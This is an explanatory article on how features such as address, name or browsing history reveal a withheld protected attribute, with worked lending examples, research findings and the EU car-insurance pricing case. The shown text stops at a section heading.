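# Proxy attributes: how other features reveal a withheld group label, and what this does to audits and fairness methods

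## What a withheld group label is and why other features reveal it

A proxy attribute is information about a person, such as a home address, first name or shopping history, that helps predict the person's race, sex or another protected characteristic without stating it. Proxies matter wherever organisations use statistical models to make decisions about people, for instance in lending, hiring, insurance and medicine. Many of these organisations leave the protected characteristic out of the model, either because the law requires it or because they expect a model without it to treat everyone alike. The remaining features usually carry some of the same information, so the model can still sort people by group.

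The Stanford MS&E 125 course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* defines a *protected attribute* as a characteristic on which the law forbids decision-makers to discriminate. The entry for that attribute in a dataset is the *group label*. In the United States, protected attributes include race, color, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability, though the exact list depends on the statute.

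*Blinding*, also called fairness through unawareness, means leaving the group label out of a model's inputs. According to *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025), it looks like a straightforward way to prevent discrimination but is generally not enough, because other variables can encode group membership. A feature or set of features that does this is a *proxy*. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) gives the example of a bank that trains a model on twenty years of loans, with no data on skin colour. The model learns that people in one postcode often default. If the postcode correlates with racial origin, refusing loans there harms people of a particular origin. Such cases are examples of *redundant encoding*, in which the remaining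 features together reveal the withheld label, wholly or in part.

Sometimes an organisation has the group label and withholds it from the model, but often it doesn't have the label at all. In *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023) attribute the missing labels in US federal agencies partly to the Privacy Act of 1974. They add that many lenders either do not ask about race or are not allowed to under federal rules. Medical records have a field for race, but it is often blank.

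### Two measures of disparity

A *disparity* is a difference between groups in outcomes or in error rates. The simplest standard, *demographic parity*, requires equal approval rates. For a lender with applicants from groups A and B:

P(approved | A) = P(approved | B)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat an objection that earlier researchers had raised: a lender can meet this standard by choosing carefully among applicants from A and carelessly among applicants from B, so long as the percentages match. They add that the standard can rule out even a perfect prediction of who will repay, since repayment rates may differ between the groups. Their alternative, *equal opportunity*, compares only the people who would pay the loan back:

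P(approved | A, would repay) = P(approved | B, would repay)

A perfectly accurate lender satisfies the equal opportunity formula, which ignores applicants who would default. The formula also depends heavily on the record of who repays, so any earlier injustice reflected in that record affects the result. Most of the calculations below use the simpler measure, the difference in approval rates. Both measures require the group label, so a lender that never collected it cannot calculate its own disparity without a substitute.

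US discrimination law makes a related distinction. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their group. Disparate impact means applying a rule that does not mention the group but burdens it disproportionately. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) apply these concepts to algorithms, calling them treatment disparity and impact disparity. Blinding removes formal treatment disparity but not impact disparity. Cofone, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, calls it a paradox that a decision-maker must ignore the protected attribute to avoid disparate treatment but consider it to avoid disparate impact.

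### How the idea developed

Redlining is much older than machine learning. Lenders denied or limited services to whole neighbourhoods, generally because the residents were poor or people of color. *Discrimination-aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) put the problem in formal terms and showed that removing the discriminatory attributes is not enough to prevent discrimination if someone can combine the remaining attributes with background knowledge.

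*Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, 2010), the longer version of that paper, gives an invented example. An analyst has a lender's past decisions but no data on race. In New York City as a whole, 25% of people fall into the bad credit class, compared with 95% in neighbourhood 10451. That difference alone doesn't show whether there is redlining. The analyst then learns from census data that 80% of the neighbourhood's residents are Black. Of every 100 people there, 5 are not in the bad class. Even if all 5 are Black, 75 of the 80 Black residents are in the bad class. The analyst can therefore conclude that at least 94% of Black residents are in the bad class, 3.7 times the citywide rate, without knowing any individual's race.

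The figures in this example show that a burden on one neighbourhood falls mostly on one group. They do not show that the lender treats Black residents of 10451 worse than their neighbours, because the comparison is with the city. By the same arithmetic, at least 15 of the 20 other residents are in the bad class too.

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) moved the argument from neighbourhoods to online behaviour. An appendix titled "Catalog of Evils" describes discrimination by redundant encoding as replacing an explicit test for group membership with one that is, in practice, essentially equivalent. They argue that group membership may be spread throughout months or years of browsing history, so that no single entry reveals it and deleting any one entry does not hide it. On Facebook, for example, they say that deleting a man's answers about his own sex and the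 sex he is interested in almost surely does not hide that he is gay, because an informal study had found that the declared preferences of his male friends predict it.

Dwork and colleagues also broadened the idea in two ways. An encoding can do harm even if nobody knows about it. And the group's share of the people a business cuts off only has to exceed its share of the population, even if the group is not a majority of those cut off.

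By 2016, the objection to fairness through unawareness was established enough that Hardt and colleagues could dismiss the approach in one sentence as ineffective because redundant encodings exist. Their own method corrects a trained model by setting different decision rules for different groups, so it needs the group label both to fit the correction and to apply it. The case against withholding the label thus led researchers towards methods that need data many organisations lack.

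Lawyers took up the subject at about the same time. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2014) argue that discrimination by data mining is almost always an unintended product of the method, which makes it hard to trace and to explain to a court. Their *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission describes Evolv, a firm that built a tool to predict which employees would quit. One of the best predictors was the distance between home and work. Evolv dropped it because residential segregation could tie that distance closely to race, but other companies kept it.

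The Evolv case is harder than redlining because distance from work does help predict who will leave. Barocas and Selbst class proxies among models that are "too good", which harm people by accurately reflecting an unequal world. They see no obvious way to decide how strongly a relevant feature must correlate with a protected group to be worrying, or how relevant it must be to justify its use anyway. US employment law offers limited help, because an employer can defend a practice with a disparate impact by showing that it is related to the job, and a model's accuracy is partial evidence of that. Barocas and Selbst think an employer could also choose proxies deliberately to hide its intentions, but they consider this less pressing because a prejudiced employer has easier ways to avoid being caught.

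### A population of 1,000 applicants

An invented example shows how much a feature can reveal. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender, 300 from group B and 700 from group A. They live in two areas, South and North. South is home to 80% of group B and 20% of group A.

| Area | Group B | Group A | All | Share in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 240 | 140 | 380 | 0.632 |
| North | 60 | 560 | 620 | 0.097 |
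| Both | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 0.300 |

The lender has the addresses but no group labels. If it knows nothing about an applicant, the probability that the applicant belongs to B is 0.30. Knowing the address raises that probability to 0.632 for someone in South and lowers it to 0.097 for someone in North.

Guessing B for everyone in South and A for everyone in North is right for 800 of the 1,000 applicants, but guessing A for everyone is right for 700. A better measure of proxy strength is the AUC (the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms). It is the chance that a classifier gives a random member of the group a higher score than a random non-member, with ties counting half. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and perfect prediction an AUC of 1. If we pick a random member of each group, the member of B lives in South and the member of A in North 64% of the time, and both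 live in the same area 32% of the time, so the AUC of the address is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities as the table, in a form that extends to further features. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | B) / P(evidence | A)

Before we know where a person lives, the odds of B against A are 300 to 700, or 3 to 7. Living in South is four times as common in B as in A (0.80 / 0.20), so the odds for a South resident are 12 to 7, a probability of 12/19, or 0.63. Living in North is a quarter as common in B as in A, so the odds for a North resident are 3 to 28, a probability of 3/31, or 0.097.

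Suppose that 80% of B and 20% of A also have a particular phone plan, and that the same percentages shop at a particular chain. Suppose too that the three features are conditionally independent, meaning they are independent within each group. Among members of B, for example, living in South makes no one more or less likely to have the phone plan, and likewise in A. Each feature a person has then multiplies the odds that they belong to B by 4.

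| Features pointing to B | Odds of B to A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| None known | 3 to 7 | 0.30 |
| One | 12 to 7 | 0.63 |
| Two | 48 to 7 | 0.87 |
| Three | 192 to 7 | 0.96 |

Together the three features nearly identify an applicant's group, though none is decisive alone. But the probability of 0.96 applies only to applicants who have all three, about 154 of the 300 in B and 6 of the 700 in A. When two features point in opposite directions, they cancel and the probability falls back to 0.30. Across the whole population, the AUC rises from 0.80 with one feature to 0.90 with two and 0.94 with three.

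Much weaker features can also reveal the label if there are enough of them. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fair machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, uses the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One visit is weak evidence of a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many such entries. If 55% of B and 45% of A have a feature, having it multiplies the odds of B by 1.22 and raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.34. With 150 such features, all independent within the groups, a typical member of B has about 15 more that count as evidence for B than against it. Multiplying the odds by 1.22 fifteen times raises the probability to 0.90.

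That calculation depends heavily on independence. Suppose the lender also records which branch an applicant uses, and everyone in South uses the South branch. Alone, the branch is as strong a proxy as the address. Once the lender knows the address, the branch adds nothing, because every South resident in both groups uses it. The odds are multiplied by 1 and the probability stays at 0.63. An analyst who overlooked this and multiplied by 4 again would report 0.87 for all 380 people in South, and expect 332 members of B where there are 240.

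Most real features add some new information about the group label but partly repeat what other features already reveal. If 90% of the B residents of South and 60% of the A residents there had some further feature, learning that a South resident had it would multiply the odds that they belong to B by 1.5, raising the probability from 0.63 to 0.72.

How far redundant encoding goes in practice depends on this overlap, and researchers disagree about it. According to the textbook, the sensitive attribute is generally redundant in large feature spaces, so a classifier trained without it will use other features as a substitute and be essentially the same. Cheng and colleagues reply that this argument assumes independent features, whereas facts about health, income and race correlate strongly with one another. In the medical records they studied, race stayed uncertain even with more than 1,000 features.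 They also don't define redundant encoding by whether the classifier stays the same without the label, because a label with no bearing on the outcome would trivially meet that definition.

### The same inference in two hands

A model can use a proxy without being told to. *Classification* gives the hypothetical example of a start-up that predicts income from DNA. The genome contains information about ancestry, and ancestry correlates with income in the United States, so a model trained only for accuracy will rely on ancestry. In the loan example, suppose a model with no group label refuses everyone in South. It approves 60 of the 300 applicants from B (20%) and 560 of the 700 from A (80%), a gap of 60 percentage points.

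An auditor can find that gap in the same way. Using the lender's decisions and census figures for the two areas, the auditor assigns 63.2% of the 380 refusals (240 people) and 9.7% of the 620 approvals (60 people) to group B. The estimated approval rate for B is then 60 out of 300, which matches the true rate because the lender based every decision on address alone. If the lender also treated A and B applicants from the same area differently, this calculation would miss that part of the disparity.

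Ruggieri and colleagues wrote in 2010 that data mining can be a source of discrimination and also a powerful aid to analysts looking for it. Cheng and colleagues add that the easier race is to infer, the better auditors can detect disparities and the more room a blinded model has to discriminate.

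## Testing how much the remaining features reveal

An analyst can directly test how much a set of features reveals about a withheld group label by trying to predict the label from them. This requires the true label for at least a sample of people, even if the deployed model never receives it. The analyst trains a classifier on part of the sample to predict the group from the features, then scores it on the rest. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) define the strength of a dataset's proxies as the AUC of such a classifier.

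A flexible classifier can memorise the people it trained on and appear to find proxies that don't exist, so it should be scored on held-out people. For their tabular datasets, Ceccon and colleagues used 80% of the records for training, 10% for validation and 10% for the final test, and repeated each experiment ten times. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) suggest using the same type of model for the test as for the real decisions, since a linear model cannot find a pattern that only a decision tree or a neural network could use. The sample should also resemble the people the system will be used on, because a feature can be a proxy in one population and not in another. An insurer's customers, for example, may differ from the general public because of how the insurer advertises.

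In *Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) ran the test on a dataset of mortgage applications from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. The other variables predicted whether a borrower was above the local median age with an AUC of 0.84, and marital status with an AUC of 0.90. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by age or marital status. Gillis regards these figures as a lower bound, because the dataset holds mostly traditional variables and algorithmic lenders are likely to have richer data.

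### Scores for small groups

AUC compares random pairs, one member of the group and one non-member, so the size of the group does not affect it. The size does affect how often a guess is right. Suppose that group B had only 30 members among the 1,000 loan applicants instead of 300, and that South was still home to 80% of B and 20% of everyone else. An analyst who assigns everyone in South to B gets these results:

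| | B has 300 members | B has 30 members |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the address | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recall (share of B the analyst finds) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| People in South | 380 | 218 |
| Members of B in South | 240 | 24 |
| Precision (share of those assigned to B who belong to it) | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| AUPRC of the address | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| AUPRC from guessing | 0.30 | 0.03 |

AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, which equals the average precision over all levels of recall. In the original population, the analyst can use the address to find 80% of B at a precision of 0.632. The analyst can find the other 20% only by assigning everyone to B, at a precision of 0.30. AUPRC is therefore 0.8 × 0.632 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.57.

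For the smaller group, the AUC stays at 0.80 even though only 24 of the 218 people in South belong to B. Cheng and colleagues relied mainly on AUPRC for this reason, since their racial groups ranged from 75% of patients to 0.2%. An AUPRC score should be compared with the group's share of the data, which is the score guessing would give. A score of 0.09 is three times better than guessing for a group of 3%, but no better than guessing for a group of 9%.

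A proxy with a low AUPRC can still be harmful. A lender that refuses everyone in South refuses 80% of B and 20% of everyone else, whether B has 300 members or 30. AUPRC measures how reliably the features identify members of the group, which matters to an auditor who wants to infer labels. AUC is a better guide to how large a gap a blinded model could create.

### Combinations and small pockets

Many organisations check features one at a time instead of using a classifier. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) cites research in which lending practitioners described looking for variables that correlate highly with a protected attribute and keeping green, yellow and red lists. Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI lending marketplace, funded Sharma's research and has applied for patents on some of the methods in it.

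Such checks can miss what two features reveal together if neither reveals it alone. Weerts and colleagues imagine a school that once admitted only boys and later became mixed. After enough girls have graduated, neither attendance at the school nor age reveals much on its own about a person's sex. But everyone who attended the school and is above a certain age is a man.

The mortgage data suggest that this happens in practice. Gillis trained an algorithm to predict default without using race, and it gave white borrowers a lower median risk than non-white borrowers. When Gillis removed the ten variables most correlated with race, the gap narrowed but did not close. Part of the narrowing occurred because predicted risks vary less across all borrowers when an algorithm uses fewer variables. This evidence is indirect, since a gap in predicted risk does not measure how well the remaining variables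 predict race.

Gillis also directly predicted whether a borrower was Black, once from the variables in the mortgage dataset, which are mostly standard inputs to loan pricing, and once from ZIP code areas alone. According to Gillis, the mortgage variables gave the more accurate prediction at nearly every cutoff. The article lists AUCs of 0.86 for the ZIP code areas and 0.79 for the mortgage variables, but these contradict its text and plotted curves, so the two numbers are probably swapped. If so, a lender that removed ZIP codes, the best-known proxy for race, would still have variables that predict race more accurately.

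Checks based on averages can also miss people whom a feature identifies almost perfectly. Weerts and colleagues give an example from the Adult dataset, which describes 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. They scored each feature by its mutual information with sex, a measure that runs from 0 for unrelated variables to 1 for interchangeable ones. A person's relationship to the householder scored highest, but only 0.271. Yet all but one of the 19,716 people with the value "husband" are men, and all but three of the 2,331 with the value "wife" are women. These two values cover 45% of the dataset. The score is low because it averages over all values, and the others reveal much less. For example, "not in family" covers 6,713 men and 5,870 women.

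Sharma measured the problem with simulated data. Each simulation had 10,000 people, 20% of them in the group, and a single feature. In one version, the chance of belonging to the group rose smoothly with the feature. In another, it jumped within one small range. In a third, a value that only 1% of people had was a strong sign of membership. With the link set at its strongest, the results were:

| Feature | Highest group share in any region | AUC | Correlation |
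|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth rise | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Small range | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Rare value | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.19 |

The AUC for the small range does not have to be so low. Sharma divided the feature into ten regions. If one region holds a tenth of the population and 91% of its members belong to the group, it contains about 45% of the whole group. A classifier flexible enough to isolate that region would reach an AUC of about 0.72. The rare value covers less than 5% of the group, so even the best classifier would have an AUC of only about 0.52.

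### Proxy capacity and a test for single features

Sharma's alternative to these averages builds on a distinction that Weerts and colleagues adopt from earlier work. *Proxy capacity* is the extent to which someone could recreate the protected attribute from a feature or set of features, and it is all that the classifier test measures. *Proxy use* is the extent to which the feature or set drives a model's predictions. A collection of face photographs has proxy capacity for race, because modern software could probably predict skin colour from them, but not every model trained on the photographs uses this information to anyone's disadvantage.

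Weerts and colleagues developed the idea for EU law on direct discrimination, which a defendant generally cannot justify. One form of direct discrimination is basing a decision on a criterion with an "inextricable" link to a protected attribute. The link can exist for only part of a group. In the British case *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The rule did not affect most men, but everyone it disadvantaged was a man. An average over all men would understate that link, so Weerts and colleagues suggest searching for subgroups in which a feature is unusually revealing.

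A strong statistical link may not be enough in court. The Adult dataset lists the race of all 23 people from Laos as Asian or Pacific Islander. Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would accept country of origin as a proxy on that basis, partly because 23 people are so few and partly because the EU's highest court has refused to presume that each country has a single ethnic origin. They say their framework can provide warning signs, but that passing it would not show that a model is free of discrimination.

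Sharma turns the search for revealing subgroups into a rule. It divides a feature into regions, which can be single values or ranges of numbers, and flags the feature if the group's share in any region reaches a threshold T:

P(group | region) ≥ T, where T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the whole population and B is the strength of evidence the organisation requires, the same quantity that multiplied the odds in the loan example. The odds of membership before the evidence are π / (1 − π). Multiplying them by B gives the odds T / (1 − T), and solving for T gives the formula.

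A single cutoff would require very different strengths of evidence for different groups. Suppose an organisation flagged any region where at least 95% of people belonged to the group. For a group making up half the population, this requires evidence of strength 19. The table shows the strength required for other groups, and the threshold that Sharma's formula gives if B stays at 19.

| Group's share π | Evidence needed to reach 95% | Threshold T at B = 19 |
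|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 614 | 0.37 |
| 0.30 | 44 | 0.89 |
| 0.50 | 19 | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | 4.75 | 0.99 |

For a group that makes up 3% of the total, the formula can therefore flag a region where only 37% of people are members. This is deliberate, because the group's share of that region is more than twelve times its usual share, and a model that penalised people there would disproportionately harm the group.

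In the loan example, living in South is four times as common in group B as in group A, so the ratio B is 4. Group B makes up 0.63 of the people in South, which is below the threshold of 0.89, so the address passes the test. It would also pass if group B had only 30 members, because the group's share in South would be 0.11 and the threshold would be 0.37.

The phone plan and the shopping chain also have a strength of 4 each, so they pass too. But an applicant with all three features belongs to B with a probability of 0.96, which is above the threshold. A lender could therefore clear every feature separately and still have a combination that nearly reveals some applicants' group. Sharma acknowledges that the rule covers only single features and leaves combinations to measures of disparate impact. The classifier test described earlier also covers combinations, so it complements this rule.

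The result also depends heavily on B, which Sharma leaves to the organisation to choose. One suggestion is to compare a feature with others that lenders already accept, such as credit scores, which differ between groups. This ties the standard to existing practice, and a lender that wants to keep its features can choose a high B. In Sharma's example with California census data, the rule with B at 3 flagged education as a proxy for the census category "some other race", which covered 11.7% of people. Among those without a high-school diploma, the share was at least 29%, just over the threshold of 28%. With B at 19, the threshold would have been 72%, and education would have passed.

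A large region can also hide a small pocket where group is easy to infer, and a small region can look revealing by chance. If 100 of the loan applicants' employers have three applicants each, and employer is unrelated to group, the chance that all three applicants from a given firm belong to B is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, so about three firms would look like perfect proxies by luck. Sharma recommends comparing the threshold with a cautious lower estimate of each region's share. Weerts and colleagues similarly warn about searching through many features, combinations and subgroups, where the number of comparisons grows exponentially.

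Lenders often have only inferred labels, such as those from Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from surname and address. Errors in these labels pull each region's estimated share of members towards the share in the whole population. In one of Sharma's examples, half the population belongs to the group, and the estimated probability of membership is 0.9 for members and 0.1 for non-members. A region where 95% of people are members then appears to have only 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%, so a true proxy would pass the test undetected.

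Sharma's correction lowers the threshold to match, in this case to 0.86. The organisation needs a sample with known labels to calculate the new threshold. The correction also assumes that, within each group, the average estimate does not vary with the feature under test. This assumption fails if an analyst uses BISG to test ZIP codes, because BISG already depends on the address.

### A test on five million health records

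Cheng and colleagues used the records of US primary care patients to test whether large feature sets come close to revealing everyone's group. From more than 7.7 million patients, they selected 5,178,620 with a surname and a self-reported race or ethnicity. About 75.5% were White, 12.6% Hispanic, 9.0% Black, 2.2% Asian, 0.5% American Indian or Alaska Native, and 0.2% Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on 80% of these patients and tested the models on the rest.

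They first compared a random forest, a machine learning method, with a standard formula, Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), which adds first names to BISG. Both methods used the same 21 inputs, mainly how common each name and neighbourhood is in each racial group. The random forest had the advantage of learning from patients whose race was known.

They then added the rest of the record in stages, for a total of 1,232 features. These included age, sex, marital status, state, smoking, language, insurance, visits, allergies and vital signs, along with 1,000 diagnosis codes and 55 types of procedure. In the table, micro scores count every patient equally, so they mostly reflect results for White patients. Macro scores count every group equally.

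| Model | Micro AUPRC | Macro AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| *Five racial categories* | | |
| BIFSG formula | 0.898 | 0.597 |
| Random forest, same inputs | 0.934 | 0.666 |
| *Six racial categories* | | |
| Random forest, name and address | 0.933 | 0.585 |
| Random forest, all features | 0.944 | 0.621 |

The two halves of the table have different starting points because the second half splits Asian and Pacific Islander patients into separate categories, one of them very small.

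A better method raised the macro-averaged AUPRC more (0.069) than 1,211 extra features did (0.036). The gain from machine learning was largest for minority groups. The AUPRC rose from 0.738 to 0.853 for Hispanic patients, but only from 0.953 to 0.964 for White patients. Cheng and colleagues concluded that most of the gain probably came from the random forest's ability to model non-linear relationships. Differences in the patients' racial mix did not explain it, and neither did simple interactions between the inputs.

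The final model would have looked better if judged by AUC alone. It used over 1,200 features and had a macro AUC of 0.907, up from 0.893 with name and address alone. But when the researchers assigned patients to a group only if its probability passed 0.5, the model found just 44% of Black patients, up from 40% with name and address. Precision for Black patients rose from 0.74 to 0.79.

The extra features raised recall much more for some groups than for others. Recall for White and Asian patients barely changed. Recall for American Indian and Alaska Native patients nearly doubled as features were added, with the largest gain coming from insurance and visit data. Recall for Pacific Islander patients stayed at about 7%, compared with 72% for Asian patients. An organisation that looked only at the micro score would conclude that the extra features revealed almost nothing, and would miss the gain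 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, one of the smallest groups.

These results fall far short of the near-certainty that the textbook argument predicts, probably because the argument assumes that features are independent, and those in a health record are not. Much of what an insurance plan or a diagnosis reveals about race may already be apparent from a person's name and neighbourhood. When each type of feature was used alone, name and address gave the best results, followed by demographic and then medical data. The researchers conclude that redundant encoding depends less on the amount of data than on whether it includes particular informative features.

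Cheng and colleagues say that their results do not rule out redundant encoding in other settings. Many fields in the patient records were incomplete. Only about 15% of patients had a recorded language preference, for example, so a feature that might have been a strong proxy was mostly blank. The study also left out medical images, from which other researchers have recovered race.

They also measured what the record adds to name and address, whereas Gillis measured what mortgage variables reveal by themselves. A blinded model that does not receive names is closer to Gillis's case. When Cheng and colleagues removed the name and address inputs and added more of the remaining features, accuracy approached that of name and address but never matched it.

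## What a model does when the label is removed

A blinded model that is trained for accuracy predicts the average outcome among people with the same features. That average depends on how members of each group with those features fare, and on how many of the people belong to each group:

E[Y | x] = Σ_d E[Y | x, d] · P(d | x)

Here Y is the outcome, x stands for the features the model receives, and d is the group. E[Y | x, d] is the average outcome for members of group d with features x, and P(d | x) is the probability that a person with those features belongs to d. The equation is a basic rule about averages, so it holds for any data, although a trained model only approximates the true averages. A blinded model therefore averages the predictions it would make for each group, weighted by the probability that the person belongs to that group.

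Each area's default rate in the training data already reflects its mix of groups, so prediction doesn't require a separate step to guess the group. Suppose the lender's records show a default rate of 20% for group B and 10% for group A in both areas. In South, 48 of the 240 members of B and 14 of the 140 members of A default. Without the group label, the records show 62 defaults among 380 people, and the model predicts 16.3%. In North, they show 68 defaults among 620 people, and the model predicts 11.0%.

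| Applicants | Number | Recorded default rate | Blinded prediction | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B in South | 240 | 20% | 16.3% | −3.7 |
| A in South | 140 | 10% | 16.3% | +6.3 |
| B in North | 60 | 20% | 11.0% | −9.0 |
| A in North | 560 | 10% | 11.0% | +1.0 |

The predictions are right on average in each area but wrong for both groups. Removing the label lowers the predicted risk for B and raises it for A, most of all for members of A who live in South.

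### How much of the difference gets through

Without the label, the model's average prediction is 15.2% for members of B and 12.0% for members of A. This gap of 3.2 points is 32% of the 10-point gap from a model that uses the label.

If membership of B adds the same amount to the default rate at every x, this share depends only on how well the features reveal the group. It equals the average of P(B | x), the probability of belonging to B given the features x, among members of B minus its average among members of A. In the loan example, those averages are 0.525 and 0.204, so the share is 0.32.

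A person with features x belongs to B with probability p, so the average of p among members of B is E[p²] / π. Among members of A it is (π − E[p²]) / (1 − π). Subtracting the two gives:

share passed on = (E[p²] − π²) / (π(1 − π)) = Var(p) / (π(1 − π))

In the loan example, Var(p) is 0.067 and π(1 − π) is 0.21, so the share is again 0.32. The share is 0 if the features reveal nothing, because p then equals π for everyone, and 1 if they reveal the group perfectly, because p is then always 0 or 1. For a single yes-or-no feature such as the area, the share equals the squared correlation between the feature and the group.

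The phone plan and the shopping chain from the earlier example are as revealing as the address, and they raise the share quickly. The share is much lower for a small group at the same AUC.

| Features | B's share of applicants | AUC | Share passed on | Gap in predictions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address | 30% | 0.80 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| Address and phone plan | 30% | 0.90 | 0.51 | 5.1 |
| All three | 30% | 0.94 | 0.64 | 6.4 |
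| Address | 3% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.6 |

When B has only 30 members, 194 of the 218 people in South belong to A, so South's average is close to A's rate. The share passed on, unlike the AUC, measures how much of a given difference between groups appears as a gap in accurate predictions.

A cutoff can turn a small gap in predictions into a large gap in decisions. If the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 15%, it refuses everyone in South and approves everyone in North, so a 3.2-point gap in average predictions becomes the 60-point gap in approval rates calculated earlier.

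### When the features explain the difference

The loan example assumes that the area matters only because it reveals the group. Suppose instead that 16.3% of people in South and 11.0% of people in North default, regardless of group. The blinded model makes the same predictions as before, with the same 3.2-point gap between the groups. But the label now adds no information once the lender knows the area, so removing it does not change the predictions.

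A lender without group labels cannot tell these two situations apart, because its records show 62 defaults in South and 68 in North either way. In practice, both effects usually occur together. If membership of B adds a fixed amount to the risk at every x, the gap in a blinded model's predictions is:

gap = difference due to the features themselves + share passed on × group effect

Removing the group label reduces the second term but doesn't change the first. The debate over car insurance in Europe is largely about how much each term contributes.

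### Men's and women's car premiums

EU law already required insurers to charge men and women the same, but it let member states exempt cases in which sex was a determining factor in assessing risk. On 1 March 2011, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down that exemption in the *Test-Achats* case, with effect from 21 December 2012. Guidelines on the ruling from the European Commission (2011) still allow insurers to use factors that correlate with sex if they are "true risk factors in their own right".

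Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, estimated what this rule would do to the prices of a German car insurer. They first used about 37,700 liability policies from 2011, before the ban, to reconstruct the insurer's pricing from sex, age, engine power, mileage and other factors. Women aged 21 to 25 paid €129 less than comparable men, women aged 41 to 45 paid €8 more, and women aged 71 to 75 paid €37 more.

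They then removed sex and refitted the formula, as they expected insurers to do, which let the other factors take over part of its effect. For comparison, they calculated a benchmark price by averaging sex out of the original formula, so that no other factor could stand in for it. The two sets of prices were almost identical for middle-aged drivers but differed for young and old drivers, most of all for young women, who still paid less than the benchmark.

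Removing sex from the formula barely reduced its correlation with actual premiums, from 0.838 to 0.836. Aseervatham and colleagues suggest that this shows how easily other variables capture part of the effect of sex. The evidence is weak, because sex made little difference to the price at most ages, so removing it would have reduced accuracy only slightly even without proxies. The comparison with the benchmark is more informative.

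They also simulated data with varying correlations between sex and another rating factor. At a correlation of 0.6, about 30% of the sex effect remained after they removed sex, close to the 36% expected from squaring the correlation. The strongest correlation they report in the insurer's data was 0.31, between sex and engine power at ages 21 to 25. By the same calculation, engine power alone could preserve only about €12 of the €129 difference. Even this would require a formula that let the effect of engine power on the premium vary with age, since young women paid less than men and older women paid more. Aseervatham and colleagues found that insurers could strengthen the proxies by adding such combinations of factors they already use.

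These are modelled prices, and evidence of what insurers charged after the ban is harder to interpret. In October 2012, Claims Journal (2012) reported that UK quotes averaged £536 for men and £425 for women, based on 21.6 million quotes from the comparison site MoneySupermarket. One month after the ban, another comparison site, Uswitch (2013), found that premiums had risen 8% for women and fallen 6% for men, narrowing the gap from 14% to 2%. Premiums for women aged 17 and 18 had risen 50%.

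A longer study by the comparison site GoCompare, covering 7 million quotes from November 2012 to November 2013, found instead that prices fell by £146 overall for men and women (Newcastle University, 2016). Only women aged 17 to 20 paid more, by £9. Car premiums had already fallen 10.6% in the year before October 2012, so neither comparison separates the effect of the ban from the general trend in prices.

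More recent quotes show that men's and women's prices can differ widely even when the formula leaves out sex. According to YouTalk Insurance's *Research shows women are really 'better' drivers than men*, an index from the comparison site Confused.com showed men paying £793 and women £701 around 2018. The site's *Car insurance price index* (2026) gives £765 and £620 for the first quarter of 2026. By September, according to *Has car insurance gone up?* (2026), the figures were £764 and £628. Men were paying 22% more than women, although the gap had narrowed from £149 to £136 in a year.

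Confused.com attributes the gap to differences in driving history, claims, mileage, occupation and type of car. For example, men are more likely to drive expensive cars with large engines, which lead to larger claims. Some of the gap is probably the first term of the equation above, the difference that would remain even if no factor acted as a stand-in for sex, but average quotes cannot show how much. Comparing a man and a woman who are otherwise alike would not show this either, because a formula that omits sex gives them the same price. An investigator would have to check whether the formula puts more weight on a factor such as engine size than it would if it also included sex.

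Whether occupation acts as a proxy for sex is disputed. Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance* reports the view of Fitch Ratings, a credit rating agency, that occupation is a valid risk factor. Fitch cites a 2011 survey in which harbour pilots, who are mostly men, received lower quotes than enrolled nurses, who are mostly women. But the survey predates the ban on pricing by sex. Insurers could still use sex directly and did not need a substitute, so the survey cannot show how they used occupation after the ban.

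A driver's title is a much stronger proxy, but the available figures do not show that insurers price on it. For the first quarter of 2025, Which? published average quotes of £1,695 for drivers using "Mr", £1,331 for "Miss", £863 for "Mrs" and £720 for "Ms". The difference between "Miss" and "Ms" is larger than the one between "Mr" and "Miss". The averages are not adjusted for age or type of car, which probably account for much of the difference among women.

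### When the records are biased

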